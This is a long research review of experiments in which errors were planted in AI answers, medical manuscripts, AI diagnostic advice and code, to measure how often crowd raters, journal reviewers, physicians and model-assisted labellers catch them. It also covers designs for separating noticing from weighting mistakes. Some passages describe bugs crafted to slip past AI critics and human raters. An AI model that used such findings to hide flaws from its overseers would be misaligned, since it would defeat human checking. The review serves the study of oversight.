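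Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model list the facts that the transcript established, then check the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. The detection rate is low, but the ordinary judges couldn't match it at any comparable false-alarm rate. Human raters might benefit from a similar list of what a complete answer should contain. Expert checklists didn't help the raters in *JudgmentBench*, but those raters were judging general quality rather than looking for gaps.

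#### Why a clean deletion is hard to make

Researchers who want to run the missing experiment on people will find it hard to remove a fact completely from a long text. In Fox and colleagues' clinical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, as did 52% of the critical details that a note-taker could plausibly get wrong, so deleting a fact from one sentence often left it in another. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. Most of the failures left the fact recoverable or made the note read unnaturally.

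Chatbot answers may well have the same problem. An answer on high blood pressure might give the starting dose in its second paragraph and again in a closing summary. If researchers delete only the first mention, the answer still gives the dose, so raters who don't complain have missed nothing. If they delete both, the summary may have a visible gap that raters could notice without knowing anything about the dose. Fox and colleagues therefore recorded how much of each removed fact remained elsewhere in the note. They found no published figure for how often people notice an omission when the fact is restated elsewhere.

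Researchers also need to check the intact version. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 7.1 per note in one collection and 10.7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. By analogy, an answer that researchers treat as complete probably already omits things a well-informed rater would want, so some apparent false alarms would be fair criticism.

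Finally, researchers have to decide which omissions matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details, they hardly agreed (Cohen's kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, although the items and one of the models had also changed. A study of long answers would need such a rubric before it began. Otherwise it would treat failing to notice a trivial omission the same as failing to notice that a warning about a fatal overdose was missing.

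### Layout

Lim and colleagues kept the problem and the final answer the same and changed how the reasoning was presented. GPT-5 wrote each solution in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning and a format that set out a plan before carrying it out. The problems were arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles, and questions that required combining facts from several passages. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so that no format could look better because its answer was right. They then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions and checked each by hand.

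Participants located the error in 95.5% of the plain solutions and 57.1% of the plan-first ones. These percentages leave out people who missed the error altogether or said they couldn't tell where it was. The raw counts give a fuller picture:

| | Plain step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions shown | 24 | 24 |
| Participant suspected an error | 22 | 23 |
| Participant named a step | 22 | 21 |
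| Participant named the right step | 21 | 12 |
| Participant also named the right type of error | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms on correct solutions | 2 of 26 | 5 of 26 |

Participants suspected an error about equally often in both formats, but counting all 24 flawed solutions, they located 87.5% of the errors in the plain format and 50% in the plan-first format. Someone giving only an overall rating might do equally well with either, but someone correcting the text would do much better with the plain format.

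The gap of 9 correct locations in 24 is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be convincing if this were the only comparison. But six formats make 15 possible pairs, so at least one is likely to show a large gap by luck. The difference in false alarms (7.7% against 19.2%) is only about 1.2 standard errors.

Lim and colleagues stress that participants preferred formats that didn't help them, but the vote was too close to establish this. The plan-first format got the most votes as the most helpful for evaluating answers, with 13 out of 50, and the plain format got 11. Participants also found the plain solutions easier to understand, rating them 4.12 out of 5 on average, against 3.62 for the plan-first ones.

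The plan may have caused the difficulty. If a false premise enters the plan and the model then acts on it, two steps look wrong, and a participant may point to the second. Lim and colleagues do not test this. They acknowledge that each format came from a different prompt, so the solutions differ in length, wording and detail as well as in structure.

Their results also provide little evidence about factual claims in prose. For the questions that combined facts from several passages, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the six formats, and these didn't include the plain or plan-first format. The 95.5% and 57.1% figures are therefore based only on errors in arithmetic or logic. A careful reader can catch those by redoing the step, but can't check a fact that way, such as the year Fleming discovered penicillin.

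#### Bullets, headings and bold type

None of the experiments described above varies visual formatting while keeping the words the same. Friedman and colleagues list paragraphs versus bullet points among the features that might affect readers, and write that comparatively little research has examined such features. This gap matters because chatbots use lists and headings heavily, and people who vote on answers see that formatting before they start reading.

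Such a test would be easier to control than any of the others. A short program could turn a paragraph into bullets by inserting line breaks and markers, and researchers could strip the markers out to check that the wording, including the false sentence, was identical in both versions. But real bulleted answers also drop words such as "because" and "however", which link one claim to the next, so a study that kept every word would test a somewhat artificial kind of list. Headings would fail the check because they add words.

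The effect of formatting is hard to predict. Bullets might make each claim easier to check, or they might make the answer look so well organised that raters don't bother checking. Lim and colleagues' participants suspected errors equally often in two formats but located them at very different rates, so a study of bullets would need to measure detection, localisation and overall preference separately. A study of bold type would need at least two versions, one that bolds the false claim and one that bolds the true claims around it, because the first could draw raters' attention to the mistake and the second could draw it away.

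## Do experts and reviewers with more time find planted mistakes?

Crowd raters often spend two or three minutes judging subjects they don't know, so they could miss planted mistakes because they lack knowledge or time. Researchers have run similar tests on people with more of both. By the 1990s, medical journals were sending reviewers manuscripts with deliberate errors, and recent trials have put deliberate errors into AI advice for doctors. The reviewers missed most of the errors, and the doctors missed many.

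### Journal reviewers

In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to researchers for peer review. The 221 reviewers who replied, 53% of those asked, commented on an average of two errors. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 review of the field. In the same year as that study, Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the paper.

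In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer was due to receive the same three papers, several months apart, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method.

| Experiment | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
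| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | about 3.3 | about 33% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

(Godlee and colleagues' eight errors appear here as major, though they may not all have been equally serious.)

A reviewer with rates like these can still reach the right verdict on a paper, because one serious error is enough to sink it. If a reviewer has the same chance p of finding each of n errors, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, then

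P(finds at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who independently catches each error with probability 0.29 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of nine errors, but only a 29% chance when there is a single error. A chatbot answer with one false sentence among thirty true ones is like the single-error case. Wu and Aji's experts, who strongly preferred a correct answer to one with several major errors, had several chances to notice a problem.

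The 95% is too high for real reviewers, because some errors were easier to find than others and some reviewers were more careful. In all three BMJ papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers did worst on errors about the study's context.

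Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which should help. If three independent reviewers each have a 29% chance of finding an error, the same formula gives a 64% chance that at least one of them finds it. The gain is smaller if they all notice the biased randomisation and overlook the context. Companies that collect several votes on each answer don't get this benefit, because they average the votes. If one rater in three spots a false claim and marks the answer down, the other two outvote that rater.

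The experiments counted only the errors that reviewers mentioned in their reports, so they may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. A reviewer who found a fatal flaw might not list the rest. In the BMJ experiment, however, reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than the others, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

#### Training

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The researchers found that it had only a slight effect on the number of errors detected. The average number detected rose from 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers, but this isn't evidence that training helped, because the average includes the untrained group and the third paper may have had easier errors.

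Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined 10 studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that the training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. If short training does so little for people who already know the subject, it probably wouldn't make crowd raters good at finding errors either. Other training, such as practice on planted errors with immediate feedback, might work better, but the BMJ packages didn't test that.

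### Doctors checking AI advice

In Biro and colleagues' experiment with draft replies to patients, primary care physicians missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the planted errors. A doctor reviewing a draft can approve it by doing nothing, which makes it easy to send a flawed reply.

A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

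| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages mix sound and flawed cases, so they understate the effect of a planted error. If the group with errors did as well as the control group on its three sound cases, its score for first-choice diagnosis on the flawed ones was about 2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7%, or 29 points lower than the control group's average. But a physician who got a flawed case right hadn't necessarily caught the error. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses probably came from people who never read the bad advice.

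The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The control group had good advice, which may have helped some physicians solve cases they would otherwise have got wrong. Part of the 29-point difference could therefore come from losing that help, and the rest from the harm done by wrong advice. The abstract attributes the whole difference to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

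Experience seems to protect doctors against planted mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

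| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was a single category, so there was no long text in which to overlook the error, and the radiologists could see the image that contradicted it. When they missed an error, it was usually because they trusted the suggestion over their own reading of the image. A crowd rater who misses a false sentence in a 300-word answer may never have looked at that sentence.

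#### When the advice comes with sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested their system, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with citations. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Because the physicians answered first, the researchers could separate advice that failed to help from advice that did harm. CORA's mistakes occurred naturally rather than being planted.

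The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In the 48 cases where a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (65%). Committing to an answer first may have made them harder to sway, so doctors who read the AI's answer before forming their own view might do worse.

How doctors judged the citations made a large difference:

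| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Chanda and colleagues write that resistance to wrong answers "fell" from 92% to 34.8%, but these figures come from two different sets of decisions, grouped by how the doctors themselves judged the sources. A doctor who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately from the answer. To show that the citations themselves lowered resistance, researchers would have to attach convincing or unconvincing sources at random to the same wrong answer. The gap is too big to be luck, which is a good reason to run that experiment.

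Deferring to CORA wasn't unreasonable. The published counts imply that its answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so accepting every answer would have beaten the 82.6% that doctors achieved with its help. When a system is usually right and a reader can't easily tell which answers are wrong, checking also introduces errors, because the reader will sometimes overrule a correct answer. The same trust did much more damage in the two trials that planted errors, where the AI advice was wrong in half the altered group's cases in one and in 12 of 40 mammograms in the other.

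### Raters with a model to help them

If people miss errors that they know enough to recognise, pointing out possible errors might help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to write critiques, short comments that name a flaw in a text, and gave the critiques to labellers (OpenAI's term for its paid raters).

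The texts were summaries of one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. For each passage, one labeller wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and the model wrote a third. The labeller also wrote down the intended flaw, usually just one. Other labellers then listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. They had no time limit and were instructed to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

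| Misleading summaries | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the intended flaw | 27% (± 5) | 45% (± 5) |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 (± 0.07) | 0.96 (± 0.09) |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The ± figures are one standard error. The gain of 18 percentage points is about 2.5 standard errors, which is decent evidence that the critiques helped, though the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. Even with the critiques, labellers missed more than half of the intended flaws.

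The last row of the table suggests that the model didn't make labellers more gullible, but they still made more mistaken critiques with its help. Dividing the number of valid critiques by their share of the total gives about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it. Of these, roughly 0.23 were mistaken without help and 0.39 with it. Valid critiques increased in about the same proportion. Whoever wrote the misleading summary also judged whether the critiques were valid. That person knew the intended flaw and may have been stricter or more lenient than an outsider.

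The critiques also lowered ratings. On summaries written by the model, labellers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found fault 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that finding more faults changes people's sense of quality. The lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate, because the model always produced a critique, even of a perfect summary, and reading eight complaints could lower anyone's opinion of a summary.

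Most of the model's critiques were about content missing from the summary, and criticisms of this kind, mostly minor, also increased the most. Criticisms of inaccuracies rose only modestly. These results fit poorly with Fox and colleagues' later finding that model judges are weak at detecting omissions. But any short summary leaves things out, so a model that often produces the critique "the summary should mention X" will be right fairly often, even if it can't find the one fact that someone has removed.

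#### Later work on assistance

The 2022 critic was weak by today's standards. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 test, the best AI reviewing system caught 71.6% of the errors planted in scientific papers, more than twice the share that the BMJ reviewers found. The papers and errors were different, and an AI system can be made to check every line, while a human reviewer gets tired, so the figures don't show how the two would compare on the same manuscript. OpenAI has also applied the idea to code review.

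A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, offers more direct evidence about people. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the design closely followed the Pakistani trial, but the treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, which was meant to set expectations. The second was a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not.

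The traffic light could help because, unlike Warren and colleagues' confidence labels, it carried some information about which recommendations to doubt. But it may not have made the physicians better at spotting errors, since they could have distrusted a recommendation simply because its light was red. That may be good enough for patient care, but a company that wants human judgement as an independent check on its models would be getting the opinion of three other models, passed on by a person.

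### What differs from ordinary rating

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people resist errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But knowledgeable readers don't question every sentence, and the BMJ reviewers, who knew their field, still missed about 70% of the major errors. Nahar and colleagues' lay participants, who read two or three sentences at a time, flagged 48% of major fabrications. Their task was easier, so their higher rate doesn't show that lay people are better checkers. A neon-green sun is easier to doubt than a flaw in a trial's method, and the lay participants only had to give a low rating, whereas the reviewers had to name each error.

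None of these experiments randomly gave some people more time than others, so the effect of time is unknown. The BMJ reviewers had three weeks, but that deadline is a poor guide to how many hours they spent. Saunders and colleagues set no limit, and labellers without help still found only 27% of the intended flaws. However, labellers were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have made them less thorough. Raters with an hour might well do little better than raters with ten minutes if they stop once they have formed an opinion.

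Sources can help or mislead, depending on where they come from. Saunders and colleagues' labellers had the passage in front of them, and the physicians in Pakistan could use reference works. In Nahar and colleagues' second study, Google results for the question lowered ratings of false answers. CORA's citations came from the same system as the answer, and doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong answer mostly gave up the right one. Rating companies that show raters a model's own references may make wrong answers more persuasive. Results from a separate search would be safer, though they could repeat the same misconception.

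Doctors and reviewers carry responsibility that crowd raters don't, which might make them try harder. The Pakistani trial couldn't test this because its cases were fictitious, so no patient could suffer from a wrong diagnosis. The closest test is one group in Godlee and colleagues' experiment, whose members didn't know they were in a study and presumably believed their report would help decide a paper's fate. They found about as many errors as the other groups, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If the five groups were of similar size (about 44 people) and each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each of the eight errors, a difference of less than about half an error, or a quarter of the average, would have been hard to detect.

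Reviewers and raters differ most clearly in what they think their task is. A reviewer's job is to find faults, and Saunders and colleagues told their labellers to list as many as they could. Chatbot Arena's voters and many paid raters only say which answer they prefer. Nahar and colleagues found that a warning beside each answer raised detection, net of false alarms, by 7 to 9 percentage points. The traffic light in the physicians' trial, which pointed to particular recommendations, raised overall scores by a similar amount. Telling people to look for errors may help less than hinting at where to look.

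## Does a small drop in rating mean the mistake went unseen?

Wu and Aji found that their crowd raters gave similar scores to true and false answers, and took this as a sign that the raters did little fact-checking. The raters may have missed the mistakes, but they may also have noticed them and given them little weight, or answered almost at random. A reward model fitted to the votes would be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Search results might help raters who miss mistakes, and clearer instructions might help raters who ignore them. Raters who answer at random need to be replaced.

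### How different crowds produce the same drop

Suppose three groups of 100 raters score an answer from 1 to 5. Raters who read the version without the mistake give it a 4, and raters who click at random give either version a 3 on average.

| Crowd | What the raters do with the flawed version | Mean, clean | Mean, flawed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few notice | 40 notice the mistake and take off 2 points each, 60 read it and miss it | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
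| Many notice | 80 notice and take off 1 point each, 20 miss it | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Random clickers | 60 click at random, 40 read it, notice and take off 2 points each | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

If a share n of the raters notice a mistake and each takes off w points, the average rating falls by n × w. Ratings show only this product, so a drop of 0.8 points could mean that 40% of raters noticed and took off 2 points each, or that 80% noticed and took off 1 point each. Among the random clickers, everyone who read the flawed answer caught the mistake, so teaching those raters to check facts would not help.

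The spread of the scores can help show how many raters noticed the mistake. An average of 3.2 could come from sixty 4s and forty 2s if fewer raters noticed, or from twenty 4s and eighty 3s if more did. But raters also disagree about clean answers, which makes the pattern harder to see, and a choice between two answers has no spread to examine. Among Wu and Aji's crowd raters, the correct answer had an expected 59% win rate over answers with major errors. If raters who missed the errors split evenly, that could mean that 18% noticed and always chose the correct answer, or that 90% noticed and chose it only 60% of the time.

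### Attention and weight

Researchers who study why people share false news face the same puzzle. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, write the value that a person expects from sharing a post x as

U(x) = −a₁βF·F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

F(x) stands for whether the post is false, and each C stands for another feature, such as how funny it is. The β terms measure how much the person cares about each feature. Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that feature and 0 otherwise, and people can think about only some of the features at once. Someone who cares a lot about truth will still share a falsehood if they aren't thinking about truth, which makes a₁ 0.

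If this account is right, a reminder about accuracy should help people who care about truth but aren't thinking about it, and do little for people who knowingly share falsehoods. In the usual reminder, participants rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. Pennycook and Rand report that, across 20 experiments with 26,863 participants, reminders increased the gap between people's sharing of true and false news by 72%. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a single question of this kind nearly tripled the gap.

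Raters of long answers might also care about truth but not think about it while rating. Nahar and colleagues' warning tag was a similar reminder, and it lowered the ratings of false answers only modestly, so inattention may explain only a small part of that result. The formula also leaves out whether a claim seems false to the reader, which is all a reader can respond to. Reminders cut sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible, so they would probably do little about a believable error such as a wrong drug dose.

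The wording of the question matters too. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, point out that earlier experiments had asked for accuracy judgements "to the best of your knowledge" but had asked whether people "would consider" sharing. When they put "to the best of your knowledge" in the sharing question, participants' answers separated true claims from false ones better. Rewording the accuracy question made no difference. A company could therefore change the drop in rating by rephrasing its question, even if raters know as much as before.

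### Designs that separate the explanations

If researchers ask about errors after each score, only a person's first score is free of the question's influence. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, warns that judging claims in sequence may have made participants more attentive to accuracy. Researchers could instead give each person a single answer, but they would need many more people.

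A rater who reports an error may not mean the planted one. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 errors that crowd workers had marked in texts and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification task. Raters therefore need to point to the sentence they think is wrong, much as Lim and colleagues' participants pointed to a step.

If each rater gives a score and marks the location of any mistake they notice, researchers can estimate n by counting the raters who found the planted sentence, and w by comparing those raters' scores with everyone else's. The comparison will exaggerate w if raters who notice more mistakes also score more harshly, but researchers can correct for this using the raters' scores for clean answers. Clean answers also give the false-alarm rate. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who dislike an answer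 tend to suspect its facts. Asking for the location helps distinguish them from raters who noticed the mistake, since they would seldom pick out the planted sentence by luck.

If we measure only preferences, people who didn't notice a mistake can seem not to mind it. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations of an automated agent's behaviour, some of which contained invented information. The inventions generally made no reliable difference to which explanations people preferred. The researchers also asked participants whether they thought an explanation contained inventions, and found no reliable link between their answers and the truth. They conclude that participants could not detect the inventions, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that. The odds that participants suspected inventions were 1.62 times as high when an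 explanation contained them, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 10, so participants may have had a considerable ability to detect them.

To find random clickers, researchers can include a comparison that any attentive rater would get right. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with one written for a different prompt, raters scored the mismatched answer lower over 97% of the time. A random clicker would do so at most half the time, so no more than about 6% of these judgements can have been random. But raters can pass this check without reading for facts, because they can see from the first line that an answer is about the wrong subject.

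In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers that people had posted on the Stack Overflow forum. They failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. In interviews, 10 of the 12 named correctness as the main influence on their preferences, and 7 said that thorough, readable explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. That suggests they missed the mistakes and would have cared about them if they had noticed. The percentages don't show how often participants preferred an answer they had recognised as wrong, which would be direct evidence that they gave mistakes little weight.

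Omissions from raters' reasons are harder to interpret. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields to choose between two answers and justify the choice in a paragraph. One question was how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. A physics expert rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves, because the two are different kinds of wave. Another physics expert chose that answer because the comparison made it easy to picture. The second expert may have overlooked the difference, or may have thought it unimportant for a beginner. The researchers asked experts to quote any incorrect information, so it is a little more likely that the second expert overlooked the difference, but experts only had to cover the points they found relevant.

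Raters might notice a mistake without reporting it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people while they viewed model-written text. Their brain responses to false and accurate words differed only when they correctly recognised the false content. This is some evidence that people who don't report a mistake haven't registered it, but each participant saw few false words, so the recordings could have missed a weak response.

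### How many false facts equal 50 missing words?

Even if researchers knew exactly which mistakes raters noticed, they could not tell whether raters care more about length than about truth. To compare the two, they would have to decide how many false facts are equivalent to 50 missing words, and there is no natural way to set that number.

The choice of which errors to plant can reverse the conclusion. Among Wu and Aji's experts, halving the correct 100-word answer lowered its rating by 133 Elo points, one minor error lowered it by 25, and several major errors lowered it by 270. A researcher who tested only the minor error would conclude that length mattered about five times as much as accuracy, while one who tested only the major errors would conclude that it mattered about half as much. The expert figures are noisy, but collecting more votes would not solve this problem.

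If every missing word lowers the rating equally, the drop for each error can be converted into a number of missing words. The crowd took off 121 points for 50 missing words, or about 2.4 points a word. Several major errors lowered the crowd's rating by 66 points, as much as about 27 missing words would, and one minor error lowered it as much as about 7. For the experts, the major errors were equivalent to about 101 missing words, which is the entire answer. These rates would not carry over to other answers, because 50 words are half of a 100-word answer but an eighth of a 400-word one, and the missing words might contain the main point or a pleasantry.

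Regression weights have the same problem. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered scores far more than factual errors did, but a refusal gives the user no answer, while a factual error may be one wrong date in a good answer. The weights depend on how bad the typical refusal and the typical error marked by raters are, so they would change if the models made worse errors.

#### Graded doses

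A better design would test several amounts of each change. Researchers could plant 0, 1, 2 or 4 false claims in answers of 100, 85, 70 or 50 words, making 16 versions of each answer. From the ratings, they could estimate how much they must shorten an accurate answer before raters like it no better than a full-length one with two false claims. If the sizes of the changes determine whether "style" or "substance" affects ratings more, the results would show where the order reverses.

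Gharsallah and colleagues' five versions, from A0 to A4, offer a model for planting false claims at several levels. In their tests, scores from RAGAS, a metric that breaks an answer into claims and compares them with a reference answer, fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2 as the pipeline altered up to about four-fifths of the marked facts. Scores from Prometheus 2, a language model trained to judge answers, fell less steeply, and it often marked down correct answers too heavily or wrong ones too lightly. With only one level of error, a researcher couldn't tell whether a judge, human or automatic, misses only small errors or is insensitive to errors of every size.

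Gharsallah and colleagues warn that the steps may not be the same size for every question, and that long, detailed answers may need heavier changes before their meaning shifts noticeably. Counting errors also ignores their seriousness, even though one tenfold overdose matters more than four wrong birth dates. Specialists could rank the planted errors by seriousness before any rater sees them. Even then, the curves would show only how raters weigh length against accuracy. To call that a bias, researchers need a view of how raters should weigh them, which depends on what the answer is for. A wrong date may matter much more in a student's exam notes than in a casual explanation of inflation.

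### Is length a matter of style?

"Style over substance" also assumes that length is style, but a shorter answer usually says less, and Xu and colleagues' experts often treated that as a reason to reject it. One question asked why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides. One answer gave hormonal and environmental causes, and the other gave a single theory. The expert chose the first because it covered more, though they noted that both had left out genetics.

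Xu and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 50 of the experts' justifications and in 50 from crowd raters who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd raters 20 times. Completeness decided the experts' choice 12 times and the crowd raters' choice 6 times. The crowd raters were much more likely to choose an answer for being concise. One praised an answer as "much more concise" and called its rival "overly detailed".

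Raters cite both completeness and conciseness as reasons for preferring an answer, and the two conflict. Wu and Aji's crowd preferred longer answers, while many of WebGPT's raters said they valued brevity, so crowd raters have no consistent preference about length. Experts and crowd raters can be compared only roughly, because they judged different questions, the experts' justifications were about three times as long, and the experts' form asked directly about missing points and false statements.

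Xu and colleagues also tested how well a simple rule, always picking the longer answer, predicted people's choices. It matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, over 129 pairs. It matched the choices of WebGPT's raters 52% of the time when a person had written one of the answers and 57% when models had written both. The experts, whose choices followed length more closely, also cited completeness more often. If length were only superficially appealing, specialists who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question should have resisted it better than the crowd. But an expert drawn to a longer answer for no good reason might afterwards describe it as more complete.

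A good counterargument is that padding adds length without adding content. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* classified 77% of ChatGPT's answers as verbose. Of those, 46% repeated information, 33% gave unnecessary background and 22% contained irrelevant material. Raters may still reward the extra length. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the depth of an answer and the number of references strongly affected evaluators' satisfaction, even when the quality was questionable.

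A study could test whether raters reward content or length by comparing three accurate versions of one answer: a 50-word version, a 100-word version that pads out the same claims, and a 100-word version that adds true, relevant claims. Raters would be rewarding length if they liked the padded version as much as the fuller one, and content if they liked it no better than the short one. Wu and Aji's answers can't settle the question, because GPT-4 wrote the long and short versions separately.

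Even padding can affect more than style. Repeating a point in simpler words can help a beginner follow it, and in Xu and colleagues' analysis, both the experts and the crowd based more of their choices on ease of understanding than on any other quality. Long answers are often meant to explain something to a non-specialist, so one that such a reader can't follow has failed at part of its purpose.

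### Which claims the ratings can support

Ratings alone can show that one group of raters, given particular instructions, ranked some flawed answers above some sound ones, as Wu and Aji's crowd raters did. That is enough to worry a developer who trains a model on such rankings, whatever the raters' reasons.

To show that raters miss mistakes, researchers need data on whether raters detect them and where, along with results on clean answers for comparison. Showing that raters notice mistakes but don't mind them is harder, because the same person must both score an answer and correctly locate the mistake in it.

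To show that raters prefer style, a study has to change an answer without changing its content, for example by padding it. Cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 removes content, so the crowd's preference for the longer version could be a preference for substance.

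## How do planted mistakes differ from those that models make?

Most of the detection rates above are for mistakes that researchers planted. They apply to a chatbot's everyday answers only if raters notice planted mistakes about as easily as those the model made itself. OpenAI has compared the two most directly, using computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained "critics", models that point out bugs to the people who rate ChatGPT's code, which required code with bugs they already knew about.

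### Planted bugs and bugs that someone caught

Paid contractors tampered with ChatGPT answers made up largely of Python code. They added a subtle bug to each answer and described it as if they had found it in a code review. They then had to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the research team. Small discriminators also struggled to tell altered code from unaltered code, so the edits left no obvious signs of tampering.

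The natural bugs came from ordinary rating work on ChatGPT, in cases where a rater had given a coding answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Contractors who reviewed code from both sets more often wrote comprehensive reviews for the natural bugs, but the planted bugs received higher severity ratings. McAleese and colleagues conclude that planted bugs are harder for people to spot and more severe on average, but are distributed differently from the errors models naturally make.

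The finding that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones depends on how the natural bugs were chosen. As the researchers point out, a person had already caught every one of them. Suppose ChatGPT's answers contain 100 bugs, and any rater has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. The first rater would find about 45 bugs, 40 easy and 5 hard. A second rater would catch about 72% of those 45 but only 45% of the original 100. Planted bugs that raters caught 60% of the time would therefore look harder than natural bugs when they were actually easier. The study shows only that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs someone has already caught, not that they are harder than natural bugs in general.

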